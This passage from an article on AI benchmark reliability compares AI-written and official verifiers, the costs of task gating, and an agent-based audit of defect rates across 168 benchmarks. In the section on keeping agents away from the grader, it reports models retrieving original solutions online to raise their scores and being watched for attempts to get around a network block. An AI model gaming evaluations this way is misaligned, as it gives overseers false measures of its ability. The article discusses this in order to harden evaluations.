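The table compares Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2, by how well the verifiers they produced agreed with the official ones on tasks that had passed the gates. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, with a missing verdict counted as an error.

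| Benchmark | Veritas | Best other harness | Worst other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but the margins are small and Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. Two runs of the best other harness on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, which is more than Veritas's lead there. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two. The large gap between the best and worst harnesses is stronger evidence than Veritas's lead that the tools around a model affect the verifiers it writes.

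The principles for writing checks mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the model used the extra information to add requirements and then rejected correct attempts more often.

Even Veritas's verifiers would often fail the first gate, because they accepted the reference solution on only 45% of Terminal-Bench tasks. They did better at rejecting failures, turning down the no-op on 97% of tasks and catching 89% of the wrong altered states.

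### Why official verifiers err in the other direction

Zhang and colleagues audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks and found that some faults made the verifier too strict, but most made it too lenient. This is probably because a benchmark's author normally has a reference solution and notices if the verifier rejects it, but can easily miss an absent check unless they also prepare incorrect solutions that are nearly right.

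When a model writes a verifier from the task description alone, it has no reference solution to run, so the verifier can require details that are only a guess at what a correct result looks like. It usually does reject an attempt that did nothing.

The most useful tests therefore depend on where the verifier came from. For an official verifier that already accepts its reference solution, near-misses (solutions that are almost correct) are likely to be the most informative. An AI-written verifier is best tested first on one correct solution, then on valid alternatives. Tasks collected from ordinary use often come without a solution, so someone has to solve them before testing the verifier.

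The finding about official verifiers also partly reflects the audit's methods. Excluding tasks whose reference solution failed could have hidden some verifiers that were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made no independent solutions using a different approach, so their test was much better at finding lenient verifiers than strict ones. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which looked directly for overly strict tests, found many.

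### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Scores are unreliable if the agent can alter the environment in which the verifier runs. Che and colleagues therefore run their verifier in a separate container with no network connection, using a copy of the agent's files and a fixed version of the grading code.

The agent's network access matters too, because even a sound verifier will accept a copied solution. When Williams and colleagues piloted SWE-Serve, all three models they tested found the original code changes online. For the full evaluation, the researchers blocked the public web and SGLang's repositories, then searched the record of every run for attempts to get around the block. Che and colleagues found that four of five combinations of model and harness retrieved original source code when they had open network access, and all four scored higher than they did without that access.

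### What the gates cost

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the cost of automated admission in *STAGE-Claw*, a benchmark for personal assistants that use programs such as a calendar, email and notes. One AI agent writes each task and its verifier, and another checks them and sends back a list of faults. Tasks needed 2.67 rounds of repair on average. Each accepted task took one to two hours and $35 to $40 to build, and people then reviewed it. Liang and colleagues stopped at 40 tasks because of the time and expense of building and running them. At the same cost per task, 500 tasks would cost $17,500 to $20,000 before paying the reviewers.

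At that price, the check includes fewer safeguards than the full procedure. The checking agent rebuilds the starting environment twice to confirm that it does not change, and it judges whether the scoring is objective, but it does not attempt the task. Preparing near-misses and valid alternatives would cost more. Liang and colleagues also admit a task if its combined score on four properties is above 80 out of 100, so a good result on one property can make up for a weakness in another, whereas under strict gates a single failure excludes a task.

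Tasks in specialised fields also need specialists to write and check them. For EngiWorld, engineers wrote the instructions, designed the reference solutions, set the success criteria and reviewed every task. AI helped with wording and code.

The gates also change what a benchmark measures, because some kinds of work are easier to check than others. Che and colleagues rejected game ideas whose success depended on how the result looked or felt to play, as well as ideas that an agent could implement directly from the instructions. The best agent solved 52.8% of the remaining tasks. This score measures performance on difficult rules that a program can check, and an agent could do much better or worse at making a game that people enjoy. SWE-Serve leaves out work that needs several graphics processors. It also replaces broad candidate tasks with narrower ones, which makes its tasks less like a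 large engineering project.

Even the no-op gate can remove important tasks. Zhang and colleagues used it to exclude the 24 τ²-bench tasks whose correct final database is unchanged, including those in which the agent should refuse a forbidden request. A benchmark that simply dropped such tasks would have more reliable verdicts, but it could no longer test whether an agent refuses when it should. Its makers could at least publish how many candidate tasks of each type failed each gate, so that readers know which kinds of tasks the score leaves out.

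## An audit of 168 benchmarks: how often tasks are broken in each subject

The audits described so far used different methods, so a higher error rate for one benchmark may only mean that its auditors searched more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues, who found no major defects in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, applied one procedure to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their results, published in May 2026, let us compare subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

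Wang and colleagues took benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model announcements and added others from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Every task had to have an answer or test that could be checked, so the results exclude benchmarks with subjective grading, such as those for creative work. They audited a sample of 100 to 500 tasks from most of the large benchmarks.

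### How the auditing agent works

Two AI agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.7, audit each benchmark. The first downloads the benchmark's files and records where each task's instruction, reference answer, tests and environment are stored. The second reads those files, looks for contradictions between them, and must cite a file as evidence for every defect it reports. An audit costs about $0.60 per task.

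To judge how serious a defect is, the auditing agent has to imagine giving only the instruction to five competent developers in the field. If most of them could reliably produce work that passes, the task is sound, however hard it is. If they could fill a gap in the instruction with some effort, such as by consulting documentation, the defect is minor. A defect is major if even an expert couldn't supply the missing information, or if the tests check something other than what the instruction asks. Accepting obviously wrong work is also a major defect, so a task with a major defect can still be passable.

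Each defect belongs to one of three types:

- Instruction defects leave out or contradict something the verifier requires. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must let other programs send keystrokes to a simulated computer. The test looks for the connection at one particular file path, which the instruction doesn't mention.
- Environment defects are conflicts between the instruction and the software or files provided, such as an instruction to inspect a project's history with the program git on a machine that doesn't have git.
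- Evaluation defects are faults in the tests or the reference answer. A question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, shows an Annunciation that Fra Angelico painted for a convent. According to the reference answer, the painting was made for a royal palace.

The rates for each subject come from static mode, in which the agent reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads test output and recorded attempts by other agents.

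### Rates by subject

| Subject | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major defect | Minor defect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agentic and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Multimodal (mainly images) | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
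| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

The rate of major defects varies even more between benchmarks within a subject than between subjects. In mathematics, the agent found no major defects in 60 problems from AIME, an American school competition, but found them in 59% of the problems sampled from NaturalReasoning. In coding, the rate was 4% for SWE-bench Verified and 41% for CLEVER.

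A few benchmarks can therefore change a whole subject's rate. The agent reported major defects in 411 of the 500 tasks it sampled from MedChain, and without that benchmark the medical rate would fall to about a third. In safety, it reported major defects in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench. Rates so close to 100% probably come from one fault that every task shares, or from a benchmark that doesn't suit this kind of audit.

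The same audit covers many of the benchmarks from earlier sections, so its rates can be compared with those of more specialised reviews:

| Benchmark | Major defect | Minor defect only | Another review's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 0% | 4% | |
| GPQA Diamond | 3% | 5% | 4% suspicious (Land and Bikel) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4% | 7% | 23% too strict (Aggarwal and Hu) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6% | 21% | 31% repaired (maintainers) |
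| SWE-Bench Pro | 12% | 19% | About 30% broken (OpenAI) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 16% | 20% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27% | 14% | About 26% changed (Zhai and colleagues) |

Wang and colleagues' agent found about as many defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro as the other reviewers did, but it rated most of them as minor. The share of tasks counted as broken depends heavily on where an auditor draws the line between major and minor defects. For SWE-Bench Pro, it ranges from 12%, counting only the major defects in this audit, to 66%, the share of tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed.

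The overall figure of 25.7% is also too high for the benchmarks that developers cite most. Wang and colleagues selected 12 prominent ones for a manual check and gave defect counts for 11. Across those 11, the agent reported major defects in 442 of 3,151 tasks, or 14%.

### Where the defects are

When a task has a fixed answer, the grading method leaves little room for error, so the main risk is that the question has more than one reasonable answer. The instructions contained 65% of the defects in mathematics, 69% in science and over 90% in IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. Nearly all the other defects in the two subjects were in the evaluation, including wrong reference answers.

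Retrieval and safety tasks often call for longer answers, which a model judge grades against a list of criteria. Evaluation defects made up 57% of all defects in retrieval and 51% in safety, because judges were unreliable or the criteria left out part of the task. Checks in tool tasks can also be incomplete. In one Toolathlon task, the agent must name three researchers who match a job seeker's interests and location, but the verifier checks only two of the names and would accept anyone called Lei Zhang for one of them.

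Agentic, professional and multimodal tasks had larger shares of environment defects because they depend on more software and files than plain exam questions, which need almost none.

The distinction between instruction and evaluation defects is partly conventional. The makers of the keystroke task could fix it either by stating the file path in the instructions or by making the test accept any working connection. Another auditor might classify many such cases as the other type, which would change the percentages but not the number of faulty tasks.

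Wang and colleagues argue that complicated environments and grading lead to more defects. The high defect rate for professional work fits this argument, but coding tasks also need elaborate environments and test suites, and their rate is almost as low as the rate for mathematics. The coding rate may be low partly because static mode misses faults that appear only when the code runs.

### Testing the auditor

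Reviewers checked 56 of the agent's major findings from the 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. In trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, they fully confirmed 92% of 25 major findings.

To find out how much the agent missed, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 separate issues from repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had proposed. The agent, running in trajectory mode on the older Claude Opus 4.6, identified 14 of them (67%), or 17 (81%) including partial matches.

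Other auditing tools have similar error rates. Buchanan and colleagues compared their agents' flags with the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents had flagged 71.4% of the repaired tasks, and 57.1% of their flags were on tasks that needed repair. The agents had helped to choose the repairs, so this test was not independent. A better test used 34 random tasks from a collection that draws on 29 other benchmarks. People reviewed all 34, including those the agents had not flagged, and confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 flags. They also found three defects that the agents had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers.

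In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong looked for unusual patterns in models' scores, as Land and Bikel did. Up to 84% of the questions Truong flagged had real problems.

### Correcting the overall rate

False alarms make the 25.7% too high, and missed defects make it too low. If precision is the share of flagged tasks that are really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the auditor flags, then

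true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Counting only full confirmations gives 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.67, or about 28%. Counting partial confirmations as well gives 25.7% × 0.91 / 0.81, or about 29%. False alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. Correcting only for false alarms would give 19% to 23%.

These estimates are rough, partly because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 83% for precision, based on 56 findings, and about 45% to 83% for recall, based on 21 known issues. Combining the extremes of these intervals gives a true rate from 19% to 47%.

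The precision and recall figures also don't quite match the rate they are meant to correct. Precision was measured per finding, while the 25.7% is a share of tasks. The agent reported 14,024 major findings on 8,819 tasks, and one correct finding is enough to make a task faulty, so precision per task could be higher than 73%. Recall was measured on a single benchmark, with a different model and in trajectory mode. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited in both modes, trajectory mode raised the share of tasks with a major defect by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Static mode caught only about half of the major defects that trajectory mode found, so its recall is probably below 67%.

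None of the 12 benchmarks that people checked covers medicine or safety, so nobody has measured the agent's precision in the two subjects with the highest rates. This further weakens comparisons between subjects. If all the mathematics flags were right but only a third of the medical ones were, and the agent missed few defects in either subject, the true rates would be about the same.

A different model might also have produced different rates. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found four kinds of flaw in records of agents' runs, using human labels for comparison. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the runs in which an agent could pass by guessing, and Claude caught 44%. For broken tools, the figures were 74% and 17%, but GPT-5.4's published scores imply that only about one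 in six of its broken-tool flags was right. Some of the false alarms came from CORE-Bench, which deliberately leaves software uninstalled because setting it up is part of the task. The record of a run may not show that this is deliberate.

### What happens to scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues also recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that trajectory mode had flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These averages evidently exclude tasks with either major or minor defects. Excluding only tasks with major defects raised the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 5 points.

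The top three agents on SWE-bench Verified kept their places. Further down, one agent rose eight places and another fell eight, but they had started only two points apart. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranking changed more. Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 11th to 4th, and ForgeCode with the same model fell from 2nd to 5th. When only tasks with major defects were excluded, the top three on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also kept their places.

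Higher scores do not prove that the excluded tasks were faulty. Let *S* be an agent's original score, *r* the share of tasks removed and *q* the agent's success rate on them. The score changes by

*r*(*S* − *q*)/(1 − *r*)

Removing tasks raises an agent's score whenever the agent did worse on those tasks than on the whole benchmark. If an agent scores 75% overall but 35% on the hardest fifth of the tasks, removing that fifth raises its score by 0.2 × 0.40/0.8, or 10 points, even if none of the removed tasks was broken.

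In trajectory mode the auditor can see which attempts failed, so it might report defects in tasks just because agents failed them. To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the agent had passed and whether the auditor had reported a major defect. If the auditor were only reacting to failure, its additional flags would fall almost entirely on failed tasks. But on most benchmarks it also flagged a substantial share of the tasks that agents had passed, sometimes a larger share than static mode did.

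This is good evidence that the auditor uses more than the result of the run. It doesn't show how much of the 9.9 points comes from defects, since the flagged tasks could be both faulty and unusually hard. A fairer comparison would remove unflagged tasks of similar difficulty and see how much scores rise. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the agents is even better, because the set of tasks stays the same. When the Terminal-Bench maintainers did that, scores rose by up to 12 points, so at least on that benchmark, much of the gain from filtering could come from removing defects.

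Filtering out flagged tasks also doesn't catch wrong attempts that pass on the remaining tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, removing flagged tasks raised scores, while stronger tests lowered them by catching wrong attempts that had passed.

### BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a cheaper tool first released in April 2026. It puts a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment into one long prompt instead of letting an agent explore the files. A model then compares them in a fixed order and merges any findings that a single repair would resolve. BenchGuard treats errors in the reference solution as a fourth type of defect. If a problem could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the model must attribute it to the instruction.

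Tu and colleagues first applied it to ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks. Its developers confirmed 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed. In one task, the instruction names one data file and the reference solution reads another. In another, the agent has to list drugs as SMILES, a code for chemical structures, but the grading script searches for a drug's ordinary name.

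These 12 can't show how many defects BenchGuard misses, since Tu and colleagues found them through the same auditing process. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a fairer test because experts had independently revised 17 of its 50 tasks, correcting 24 separate issues. The best single model fully matched 13 of the 24 (54%), while five models together matched 20 (83%). Requiring at least three models to agree would have reduced the matches to 11.

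Wang and colleagues ran their own agent on both benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in BenchGuard. The agent found 10 of the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, the same number as BenchGuard, and 15 of the 24 issues in BIXBench, where BenchGuard found 13. Two extra issues are too few to show that exploring the files works better than a single prompt.

Tu and colleagues found that recorded attempts only sometimes help models find defects. Given the agents' full programs, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. On BIXBench, where only summaries of the runs were available, one model improved considerably and two did worse.

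The experts' revisions were also incomplete. In one BIXBench task, the reference program drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this but the experts had not, so the comparison counts a probably correct finding as unmatched.

Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues spent less than an hour sorting through the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions, and identified five more groups of likely errors.
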